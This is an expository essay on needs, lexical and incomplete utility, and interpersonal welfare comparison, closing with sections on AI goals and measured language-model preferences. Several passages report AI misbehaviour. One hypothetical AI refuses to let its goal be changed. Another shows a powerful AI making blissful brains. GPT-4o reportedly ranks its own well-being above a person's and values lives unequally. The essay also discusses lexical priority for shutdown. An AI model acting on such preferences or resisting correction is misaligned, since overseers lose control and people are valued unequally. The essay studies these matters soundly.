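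To address that problem, Smith develops Chad Lee-Stronach's idea that people may simply ignore some risks. Smith would identify these risks by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. One attraction is that abnormality does not add up as probabilities do. If two accidents would each be extraordinary, it would still be extraordinary for at least one of them to happen. But car crashes are not very abnormal, so this approach does not seem to explain why people can reasonably drive to the beach.

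A simpler fix is to cap the total value of pastimes. Smith mentions this approach for harms to different people, where it has a serious drawback. If each extra headache counts for less, some people's headaches matter less than others'. This is much less of a problem within one life, since Ana's hundredth holiday probably does add less than her first.

Suppose Ana's first holiday is worth 5 points and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, so the total never reaches 10. If a year of songs is worth a million points, no number of holidays can outweigh it. The first holiday is still worth taking, though, if the chance of losing that year as a result is below five in a million. An ordinary utility function can therefore rule out the trade Fardell objects to and still let Ana accept a small risk for a beach holiday.

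Fardell would reject this formula as an account of needs because it again treats the difference between songs and holidays as one of amount. It also fails to capture the second claim, since it would have to give points to Ana's mother too, which would make her worth some number of songs. But it expresses the first claim better than lexical priority does.

### Lists and sets of numbers

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some lexical rankings have no utility function, even when there is no risk. Suppose that N and P can both take any value on a continuous scale. At each level of N, the function must give two units of pastime a higher score than one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Every higher level of N must score above both, so the gaps for different levels cannot overlap. Dean completes the proof in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* by observing that each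 gap contains at least one fraction. There would have to be as many fractions as levels of N, but a continuous scale has too many points to pair each with a different fraction.

This matters less in practice. Dean also proves that if the options can be put in a list, even an endless one, any complete and consistent ranking of them has a utility function. Ana's options can be listed this way if her needs are measured to a fixed number of decimal places, and nobody can measure them to infinitely many.

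When risk is involved, three outcomes are enough to make lexical priority conflict with expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by their average utility. Under the theory's continuity axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a year of songs with a holiday, B the same year without one, and C a year with no songs. Under lexical priority, a gamble with any chance of C is worse than B, and A for certain is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no multiple of the lesser good equals the greater one.

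Fardell's second claim challenges a different axiom, completeness, which requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) note in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that the founders of expected utility theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern, themselves found completeness "very dubious".

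Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, drop completeness and replace the single utility function with a set of them. One option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They prove, under a technical condition on the range of possible outcomes, that preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy continuity and a form of independence for gambles. This independence requires only that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix both of them, in the same proportion, with a third, which is different from the independence Fardell rejects.

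Suppose Ana has to choose between going on tour and staying with her mother. One function in her set gives more weight to songs, and scores the tour at 13 and staying at 7. Another gives more weight to her mother and reverses the scores. The functions rank the options differently, so she prefers neither. She isn't indifferent, because then a nicer hotel on the tour would be enough to make her prefer the tour. If the hotel adds half a point, the tour scores 13.5 on one function and 7.5 on the other, and both rankings stay the same. This seems realistic, since few people would let a nicer hotel decide between their vocation and their mother.

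A set of utility functions still captures only part of Fardell's view. Each function sets a rate of exchange between Ana's songs and her mother, and the set leaves open only which rate is right. A good enough tour could therefore outweigh her mother on every function. One could add functions that give weight only to her songs or only to her mother, but then Ana would have no guidance whenever the two conflict. Fardell thinks Ana can often resolve such conflicts by specifying her commitments, and a set of functions does not describe how she does this.

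McCarthy and colleagues prove that preferences that lack both completeness and continuity can still be represented with lists of numbers, provided they satisfy a strong independence condition for gambles. Someone could therefore write down an objective that ranks needs above pastimes without ranking the needs against each other, but it would leave many of Ana's hardest choices unresolved.

### Learning one person's preferences

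In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply both departures from standard theory to AI. They model an AI system that is supposed to act on a person's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The system can act on its best guess, do nothing, or defer to her.

Developers often collect such choices by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. The person usually has to pick one, even if she finds the two incomparable. The developers then use the choices to train a reward model, a program that scores new answers. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that someone who has to choose between incomparable options gives her different concerns weights that vary from one occasion to the next. If Ana gives 60 per cent of the weight to the function that favours songs, the tour beats staying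 at home by 10.6 to 9.4. If she gives it 40 per cent the next day, the result is reversed. Her two concerns have not changed, but a system built on the assumption that she has one utility function would treat the reversal as an error.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a system is certain of a person's utility function and treats her as prone to error, deferring to her is never its best option. If she can answer that the options are incomparable, and is otherwise rational, no alternative is clearly better than deferring. But people also change their answers because they are tired or bored, and some would use an "incomparable" button to avoid thinking, so developers would still have to separate real conflicts from carelessness.

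Benavoli and colleagues use lexical priority to ensure that an AI system shuts down when told to. If obeying the instruction earns a fixed bonus, enough completed tasks will outweigh it, just as eleven holidays outweighed a year of songs. If the bonus is infinite, the system can't distinguish better from worse ways of doing its tasks. They therefore put the shutdown instruction first in a lexical order and everything else second.

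They acknowledge that a system that gave lexical priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive to a café for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for what follows, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

Most human needs are more like the rule against killing. A system can obey an instruction to stop, but it cannot guarantee that Ana will keep writing songs or that her mother will stay well. Almost anything it does for Ana could slightly change the chances of both, so if its objective gave those needs lexical priority, it could hardly ever help her with anything else.

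## Can one utility function serve for all people?

Anyone who managed to write a utility function for Ana would need a different one for her friend Ben, who cares much more about mathematics than about music. A government serves millions of people, and its work would be far easier if one function fitted all of them. Several economists have argued that one does. They accept that people prefer different things, but think these differences have causes that a single function can take into account.

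### One function with the differences inside it

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm wrote in *Justice et équité* (1972) that at bottom everyone has the same needs, tastes and desires. When two people's preferences seem to differ, something must cause the difference, and Kolm proposed to include that cause in what they are ranking. Suppose Ana would rather spend an hour at the piano than solve equations, and Ben wouldn't. Both might still agree that an hour at the piano is better for someone with Ana's ear and training than for someone with Ben's. Kolm thought that if we did this with everything that sets people apart, their preferences would coincide. He called the shared ranking a "fundamental preference", and held that a ranking shared by all human beings would describe human nature.

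Kolm credited the idea to the economist John Harsanyi, whose paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) contains an early version. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi considers someone who can't use a concert ticket and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, which requires estimating each friend's utility. Harsanyi wrote this utility as V(A, R), where A is the friend's situation and R lists the psychological characteristics that come from the friend's genes, education and experience. V stands for the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone. Nobody knows V exactly, so people use their own rough estimates and sometimes misjudge others badly, especially those from a very different background. Harsanyi thought that such judgements could still be meaningful even when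 they were mistaken.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow used a similar function, w = u(x, y). Here w is how well off a person is overall, x is the person's circumstances, such as possessions, rights and opportunities, and y is the person's own traits, desires and ends. With wine, for example, Arrow would count both the wine and the person's ability to enjoy it and tell one bottle from another.

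To see how one u can fit two very different people, let x be the hours of music and mathematics that someone gets, and let y be the weights that the person gives them. The function multiplies each number of hours by its weight and adds the results. Ana's weights are 0.9 for music and 0.1 for mathematics, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8. Ten hours of either activity then have these values:

| Ten hours of | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Average weights (0.55, 0.45) |
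|---|---|---|---|
| music | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| mathematics | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

A planner who knows both sets of weights will give Ana music and Ben mathematics, for scores of 9 and 8. A planner who uses the average weights will give them both music, because music scores 5.5 on those weights and mathematics scores 4.5. Ben then gets 2 instead of 8.

Average weights can lead to the right choice. If the town can afford only a concert hall or a mathematics library, music is worth 11 to the two people together and mathematics 9, so choosing by the average gives the better result. But it can give a worse result when the planner could have given them different things, and a company that pools everyone's answers to train one AI model can make a similar mistake. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, observes that economists who want to maximise the sum of people's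 utilities usually avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same function. In the example, this means giving everyone the same y.

u is universal only in form. Everything specific to Ana or Ben is in y, so nobody can use u to help Ben without finding out what he is like. Kolm himself called the procedure tautological, since it works whatever people prefer.

In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that tastes change little over time and differ little between people, and that economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and what people have learned to do. In one of their main examples, listening to music makes a person better at appreciating it, so each later hour yields more appreciation. Ana and Ben might value musical appreciation equally, but Ana gets more of it from an hour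 of music because she has been listening for years.

If Ben had grown up with Ana's piano teacher and record collection and still found music dull, that would be evidence against this claim. Stigler and Becker could answer that Ben was born with less ability to appreciate music, but each such answer brings their view closer to Kolm's, which fits any behaviour. They also wanted to stop economists from citing a change of taste whenever a prediction failed, not to measure how well people's lives go. Even if they are right about why Ana and Ben differ, Ben still gets little out of ten hours of music now.

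A universal function almost certainly exists if y can include anything. But its existence doesn't settle whether people would agree with how it ranks one person's life against another's, or whether a government should act on the ranking even if they did.

### Would people agree about whose life is better?

Economists call preferences over circumstances and personal characteristics together extended preferences. An example is preferring to be Ana, with her tastes and a piano, rather than Ben, with his tastes and a shelf of mathematics books. Extended preferences matter because many economists hold that only preferences can reveal how well off someone is. Ana's ordinary preferences show that she is better off with music, and Ben's show that he is better off with mathematics, but neither set shows which of the two is better off. If everyone had the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi and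 Arrow expected, those preferences could show this.

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, an essay in Sen and Williams's volume, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1982) argued that free people would not agree on one utility function. He imagined a society with two groups. One values beauty, the contemplation of nature and the gentle care of living things. The other values self-discipline, and enjoys risk and the excitement of rivalry. Each looks on the other's way of life with distaste, if not contempt. If both groups accepted u, a member of the first group would have to admit that he would be better off as a successful competitor, with a competitor's ambitions, whenever that life scored higher on u. Rawls thought the groups' aims had too little in common for any such ranking, and called their conceptions of the good incommensurable.

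Kolm could reply that the two groups disagree only because each judges the other's life by its own values, and that those values should be part of what is ranked. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why this doesn't help. Broome would rather be an academic, even in the conditions of British academics at the time, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values. He prefers the academic's life because he cares about knowledge, though he knows that as an adviser he would not care much about it. A financial adviser would probably make the opposite choice. Even if Broome adds the causes of his preferences to the description of each life, his preferences are still shaped by the causes that acted on him. He calls it "a fantasy" to think he could escape their influence by contemplating them.

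The same mistake can occur in the mathematics. In the table, Ana's music scores 9 and Ben's mathematics scores 8, which makes it look as if Ana gets slightly more out of her favourite activity. But if we divide each person's scores by that person's weight for music, ten hours of music are worth 10 to each of them, while ten hours of mathematics are worth about 1.1 to Ana and 40 to Ben. The new scores describe each person's preferences exactly as well as the old ones. Yet a planner who used the scores to decide which of them should get ten hours of lessons would choose Ana with the old scores and Ben with the new ones. The old scores came from making each person's weights add up to 1, which we did for convenience and not because of any fact about Ana and Ben. Broome's point, more generally, is that u contains a separate ranking for each y, but no information about how to compare one ranking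 with another.

Harsanyi thought we could compare different people's gains without relying on their choices. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's book, he pointed out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when a family at the end of a trip has one nut left and has to decide who needs it most. They do it by imagining themselves in the other person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing. This relies on what he called the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's basic psychological reactions are much the same as ours once we allow for such differences. No one can test the postulate, because no one can observe another person's feelings directly. But Harsanyi argued that we already rely on it when we believe that other people have feelings at all, so it would be illogical to reject it when we compare their gains.

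This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all such comparisons are meaningless. It works best for hunger and pain, where people have few differences to allow for. Harsanyi admitted that it might fail for a very esoteric kind of abstract art. Someone who cannot see the appeal, however hard he tries, may be unable to tell whether the art's admirers enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. Harsanyi considered such cases exceptional and thought few public decisions depended on them. But they may be fairly common for higher needs. A council choosing between an opera house and a climbing centre, for example, needs to know how much each would mean to people whose enthusiasm most councillors don't share.

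Harsanyi also suggested looking at what people will risk. If someone risks his life to escape a regime that has barred him from university, a university education must matter a great deal to him. His choice is better evidence than a high rating on a questionnaire, but it shows how much he values education relative to his other concerns, including his safety. By itself, it can't show whether he would gain more from a university place than Ben would.

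Broome finds another argument for agreement in both Harsanyi and Arrow. If Ben took on all of Ana's characteristics, nothing of Ben would remain, so her life would be exactly as good for him as it is for her. The same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. So if Ana's life is better than the financial adviser's, it is better no matter who imagines living them. Broome accepts this but denies that everyone must therefore prefer the better life, because people can give different weights to knowledge and comfort without being irrational or misinformed. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better.

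Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, has no doubt that comparisons between people are possible, but concludes that they must rest on something other than preferences. A ranking with gaps could still settle many comparisons, since we can see that Ana and Ben are both better off than someone dying of thirst without deciding whether Ana is better off than Ben. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models such incomplete rankings mathematically.

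### Comparing lives without unanimity

Later defenders of extended preferences have tried to do without universal agreement. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, starts from two faults in Harsanyi's method, which asks an observer to imagine being someone else. The observer may be unable to take on some of the other person's attributes without becoming a different person. People may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how well it goes, as when someone would rather be an unhappy nurse than a happy thief. Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. The observer asks what she would want for Ben if she cared about him, rather than what it would be like to be Ben. Adler lets sympathetic observers disagree and builds interpersonal comparisons from their different rankings.

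In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) object that when Adler's observer compares two different people, she is really judging which of them is better off. Her judgment is a belief about well-being, so it can't show that well-being depends only on preferences. They also think Adler gives up on ordinary extended preferences too early. Ana can prefer to be Ben while knowing that she is Ana, just as a sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

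The trouble, according to Greaves and Lederman, comes when people's extended preferences differ. A method for combining them should respect what each person prefers for their own life, and it should respect any preference that everyone shares. These demands can conflict. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each choose a busy life over a quiet one for themselves. But everybody, including Ana and Ben, would rather be quiet Ana than busy Ben, and would rather be quiet Ben than busy Ana. Then:

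- Busy Ana is better off than quiet Ana, because Ana prefers it.
- Quiet Ana is better off than busy Ben, because everyone prefers it.
- Busy Ben is better off than quiet Ben, because Ben prefers it.
- Quiet Ben is better off than busy Ana, because everyone prefers it.

The ranking is circular, although no individual's preferences are. Ana and Ben merely disagree about which life would be better for the other.

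Greaves and Lederman consider three ways to avoid this and find a serious problem with each. First, a theorist could overrule people's preferences about their own lives, but the theory was supposed to respect those preferences. Second, a theorist could require rational people to follow the facts about who is better off, while letting them disagree where there are no such facts. One life would then be better than another only if no rational person preferred the other, and in a whole country someone nearly always will. If even one citizen thought education was harmful, an educated life would not be better than an otherwise identical uneducated one. Third, a theorist could define rationality so strictly that fully rational people always agree. But this is circular: a life is better because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life.

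Even a theorist who avoided the circularity would need a rule for combining many rankings into one. Arrow proved that with at least three options, no such rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that a related problem arises here. They recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

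Greaves and Lederman also sketch two ways to compare people without extended preferences. The first uses each option's position in a person's own ranking, so that Ana with music and Ben with mathematics are equally well off if each has their favourite. This is simple, but it treats someone who barely minds which option he gets the same as someone whose life depends on it. The second treats strength of desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people, as parents do when they say one child wants the last scoop of ice cream more than the other. This is closer to how people usually think, though philosophers have hardly begun to work it out.

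### Should a shared ranking guide policy?

Harsanyi wanted to compare people's utilities so that he could add them up. He proposed that anyone making a moral judgement should choose between societies as if they had an equal chance of being each person in them. A rational chooser would then pick the society with the highest average utility. He excluded envy, malice and sadism, and replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were well informed and thought carefully. If we accept the numbers in the table, a society that gives Ana music and Ben mathematics averages 8.5, and one that gives them both music averages 5.5.

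This gives a single objective for everyone while allowing people to want different things. But it can disadvantage people who get less out of life. Suppose depression halved both of Ben's weights, so that ten hours of mathematics were worth only 4 to him. If only one person could have lessons, the planner would now have even more reason to choose Ana. Arrow noted that maximising the sum of utilities shifts wealth towards more sensitive people. He found a similar problem with maximising the welfare of the worst-off person, who may be unable to get much pleasure from anything. Resources would then go to that person even if they did little good.

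Rawls worried most about what accepting u would do to people. If a higher score is always better, a person's traits and ends are things to improve, just like their circumstances. Suppose Ben lives in a town that offers only music, so he scores 2. The town could hire a mathematics teacher, which would raise his score to 8. Or it could change Ben so that he had Ana's weights, which would raise his score to 9. The function ranks the second plan higher. Rawls called people who thought of themselves in this way "bare persons". They would be ready to give up any conviction, attachment or loyalty if that promised them a higher place in the ranking. He thought such people made psychological sense only if agreeable feeling was all that mattered to them in the end.

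Arrow, who had supplied the formula, was also uneasy about it and never endorsed the policy of maximising u. In 1977 he wrote that reducing someone to a list of qualities meant "denying his individuality in a deep sense", though he admitted that he could not express this well and was not sure he could defend it. He had written in an earlier review of Rawls that people who are truly individual must be "somewhat mysterious and inaccessible to each other".

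A planner could promise to change only people's circumstances and leave their traits and ends alone. That would protect Ben, but the protection would come from the promise, not from u. The promise would also be hard to keep, because schools, advertising and the distribution of income all affect what people want. In another essay in Sen and Williams's volume, the economist Frank Hahn considered asking people which preferences they would prefer to have. He pointed out that policy can change these preferences too. A person might prefer a soldier's outlook to a scholar's in one society and the reverse in another.

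This doesn't show that changing what people want is wrong. Ben might be glad that a good teacher had given him a love of music. He would have come to it by listening and deciding for himself, but u gives the same score to a love of music that someone imposed on him.

### Rawls's alternative

Rawls wanted a way to compare people's situations that left their ends out altogether. He wrote it as g = f(x, p). Here x is a person's share of primary goods, which are things that citizens need whatever their particular aims:

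- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation
- the powers that go with positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that normally give citizens a sense of their own worth

The personal part, p, is the same for everyone. It includes only what people need to be free and equal members of society, above all a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. The number g is an index of primary goods. Two citizens with the same g are equally well placed as far as justice is concerned, even if one is much happier.

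Although p is constant, f does not repeat the planner's mistake of using average weights, because those weights are a guess about what Ben wants and p is not. A planner who follows Rawls could give Ana and Ben each enough money for ten hours of lessons. Ana would buy music lessons and Ben would buy mathematics lessons, and they would end up with 9 and 8, even though the planner knew nothing about either of them.

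That result depends on prices. If music lessons cost twice as much, Ana could afford only five hours, which are worth 4.5 to her. Rawls accepted this kind of inequality. He compared a man who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes, and held that neither has a claim to a larger income. He argued that citizens can adjust their aims to what they can reasonably expect, and that it would be unfair to make people with modest tastes pay for those who did not adjust. Rawls thought that excusing the wine lover because he can't help his tastes would treat citizens as "passive carriers of desires".

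Arrow had already raised a harder case in 1973. A haemophiliac might need about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If he has the same income as everyone else, he is worse off. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but someone would have to decide how much wealth a given amount of health is worth. Arrow thought that this was in principle as hard as comparing people's utilities, a problem primary goods were meant to avoid. Rawls's essay leaves special medical needs aside by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. He allowed that these cases might require a different measure, such as Amartya Sen's index of basic capabilities.

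Ana's songs fall somewhere between the wine and the medicine. She won't bleed without them, but if Fardell is right about commitments, she can't simply switch to wanting something cheaper. This makes it harder to defend Rawls's assumption that citizens can revise their ends to suit their share. The assumption also makes his citizens look a little more like bare persons than he would have liked, although they change their aims to be fair to others rather than to get a higher score.

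Rawls also argued that, regardless of how easily people can change, the strength of a desire does not by itself give anyone a claim on public resources, just as the strength of someone's hostility to another religion gives no reason to suppress that religion. So even if Ana's need is real, her fellow citizens may not owe her a piano, and Fardell would accept this.

So f doesn't measure how well Ana's life is going, and Rawls never said that it did. He thought that different relationships call for different comparisons. Doctors consider what their patients need to get well, and friends need to know each other's tastes to choose good birthday presents. Rawls proposed primary goods for judging a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and its economy. A tax office can treat Ana and Ben fairly without knowing that one writes songs and the other likes equations.

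## Would an AI without human needs come to have human goals?

When someone judges which of two people would gain more from something, they assume that the two have much the same basic psychology. It isn't safe to assume that an AI system shares this psychology, because it has no body to feed and no ancestors who survived by making friends. Yet some people expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to care about knowledge, beauty and people's happiness, because they think these are useful or that any intelligent being would see their worth.

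Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that an AI without human needs would come to have human goals. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, they use curiosity as their example.

### Curiosity without delight

Any agent has to investigate the world to achieve much. People do this partly because they feel curious, enjoy finding answers and value knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could investigate just as usefully without any of these attitudes by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do if it finds something out before it acts.

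Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, and option B, which always yields 6. A yields 5 on average, so an agent that knows nothing more should take B. If the agent could first find out what A would yield, it would take A when A yields 10 and B when A yields 0, for an average of 8. The information raises the expected value from 6 to 8, so it is worth 2.

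Now suppose B pays 12. The agent should take B no matter what A would have paid, so the information is worth nothing. A person might still want to know, just as poker players who have folded like to see the next card. People also study dead languages and distant galaxies without expecting the results to change any decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could notice that searching without knowing what it will find sometimes turns up something valuable, and make a policy of such searches. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee, such as buried treasure found by someone who digs up an odd patch of ground out of mere curiosity. If digging costs 1 and one patch in fifty hides something worth 100, the policy gains 1 per hole on average, although nearly every hole is empty.

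They also doubt that anyone could persuade an AI to become curious by describing how pleasant curiosity is. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that, if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would not want to change back. But it would also predict that the change would lead to fewer cubes, so it would refuse. In the same way, few people would take a drug that made them ecstatic whenever they opened a car door, even though opening car doors is useful.

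This is a good argument against the idea that an AI would come to love knowledge just because knowledge is useful. It is less convincing for an AI that already loves knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic drive to explore might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. But if the AI valued discovery for its own sake, it would have the same reason to keep that goal as an AI that wants cubes has to keep wanting them. They accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies as ends, as people did, though they doubt the result would look much like human curiosity.

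### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to boredom, friendship, honour and humour. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might try every plausible recipe once, then eat the best one forever. It would know that a person would find this boring, but would not care.

Developers could still give an AI human goals fairly easily if all those goals followed from one or two simple ones. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that they don't. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement and adventure. In his view, people don't value all of these just because they bring happiness. An AI with little power that cared only about happiness might well give people more freedom, since freedom makes people happy. But a very powerful one could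 produce more happiness by creating huge numbers of brains and keeping them in bliss, and people who find that horrifying want something besides happiness.

The thesis is that human values contain a great many independent facts, that no short rule generates them, and that a description that leaves out even a small part may lose nearly all the value. For example, an AI might follow a description of a good life that leaves out only the requirement that someone be conscious to experience it.

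Yudkowsky supports the second part by pointing out that almost no long strings of data can be compressed into much shorter ones. That applies to strings chosen at random, but evolution and culture did not produce human values at random, so those values may contain patterns that make them easier to describe. The failure of particular shortcuts, such as maximising happiness, is better evidence. Even the short list of needs in self-determination theory would not give a developer a short program, because the program would have to define competence in a way that an AI could not satisfy by letting people win rigged games.

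However, the thesis is about what an AI would need to contain if it could learn nothing more from people once it was finished. It doesn't rule out an AI learning a long, complicated description of human values from examples.

### Truth, beauty and goodness

Zsolt Tanko defends the opposite view in a LessWrong essay of May 2026, *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). Tanko argues that any superintelligence would come to value three things:

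- Truth, because an agent has to perceive the world accurately to act effectively in it.
- Beauty, because elegant ideas tend to be simpler, apply more widely and work better.
- Goodness, because an agent that has to keep itself going will find some things good for it and others bad, and this concern will shape how it understands everything else.

Tanko claims only that a superintelligence's motives could not be completely arbitrary, not that such an AI would treat people well or that current systems have these values.

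A reader objected that these three goals might only be means to other goals, and that an AI might find more beauty in spirals than in human beings. Tanko replied that a few of the goals useful to every agent are more basic than the rest, including these three. As early evidence, Tanko said that people have become more concerned about animals and the environment as they have become better able to meet their own basic needs.

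The case that an AI without human needs would come to value truth is the strongest, but an agent that calculates the value of information would also seek truth, and only as a means to its other goals. The case for goodness is the weakest, because what is good for one creature may not be good for another, as with a tapeworm and its host. People's growing concern for animals is weak evidence that such an AI would come to care about others, because people already had some capacity for sympathy.

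Tanko's view is more plausible if means can turn into ends, as they did for Allport's retired sailor. An AI that spent its training looking for elegant explanations might come to want them for their own sake. But that would depend on how it was trained, not just on how intelligent it was. The essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* also ties an AI's goals to its training. It accepts that a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal, but predicts that one descended from language models would carry the deep structure of human values.

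### Building needs into a machine

Developers could also give an AI needs deliberately. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) propose an agent with a list of needs, each with a long-term priority and a current level of dissatisfaction. The agent's motivation to meet a need is the product of the two. Like Maslow, they think higher needs can be expressed as combinations of basic ones. In their design, the agent's need for knowledge would be met by making the world more predictable to it.

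Suppose a robot's need for energy has a priority of 3 and a dissatisfaction of 0.2, and its need for novelty has a priority of 1 and a dissatisfaction of 0.9. Multiplying priority by dissatisfaction gives a motivation of 0.6 for energy and 0.9 for novelty, so the robot explores. Exploring lowers its dissatisfaction with novelty to 0.3 but raises its dissatisfaction with energy to 0.3. Weighted by priority, this is a gain of 0.6 for novelty and a loss of 0.3 for energy, so the total reward is 0.3. The motivations are now 0.9 for energy and 0.3 for novelty, so the robot goes to recharge.

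This robot would alternate between exploring and resting much as an animal does, but combining such needs might not produce a scholar's love of knowledge. An agent that wanted only predictability could get it by staring at a blank wall. If it also wanted novelty, it might settle for an endless supply of easy puzzles, whereas a historian may want to understand one particular war.

Kolonin and Krykov tested a small version on a program that learned to play ping-pong against a wall. It had four needs: to succeed, to avoid failure, to encounter new situations and to have its expectations confirmed. They varied the priorities of the first two. When they gave both equal weight, the program learned more slowly and sometimes not at all, because punishment discouraged it from exploring. The experiment did not test whether higher needs can be built from basic ones.

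These may not be needs, either. The program comes to no evident harm when its dissatisfaction stays high, so they are closer to what Murray called drives. Montemayor (2023) argues in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* that this is a serious gap, because genuinely intelligent agents satisfy needs of their own, and machines cannot care as humans do because humans are animals. But a chess program has no need to win and still plays to win, so a machine might pursue human goals without having human needs.

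### Preferences learned from human writing

Language models already show something like this. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to give better answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models have consistent preferences, meaning that they reliably choose some outcomes over others. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer. The outcomes ranged from a fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's.

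Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. If outcome x has mean μ_x and variance σ_x², and y has mean μ_y and variance σ_y², the model should choose x with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

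The more capable a model was, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models had learned from much of the same text.

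Some of the preferences were recognisably human. When choosing between $1,000 now and more money later, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, discounted the future along the same kind of curve as people do. A language model has no rent to pay, so it probably learned this impatience from people. Few people would defend some of its other preferences. Its choices implied that it valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American ones, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American.

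Later work supports the consistency but gives reasons to be cautious about the numbers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 82 models, given a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings, chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investments kept a fairly stable order of preference, but that the strength of their preferences was unstable, which showed only when they were nearly indifferent. An exchange rate such as ten lives for one estimates the point where a model is indifferent, so it is probably less reliable than a ranking.

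### Do these preferences affect what models do?

People work harder for outcomes they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first replicated the earlier finding in seven models, with utilities that predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their entry won. They varied how highly the model had ranked that outcome.

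Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, but entries from models that were simply urged to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time. So the models could write better entries, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not lead them to do so.

This may not hold for every kind of task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. A model that writes one essay has no chance to give up halfway, so persistence may reveal preferences that essay quality does not.

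In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models were more likely to choose the shorter one if the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues find it hard to explain by what developers reward, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Human writing seems a likelier source, because it is full of complaints about boring jobs.

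The models also nearly always preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. This is less surprising, because the researchers wrote those questions to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like.

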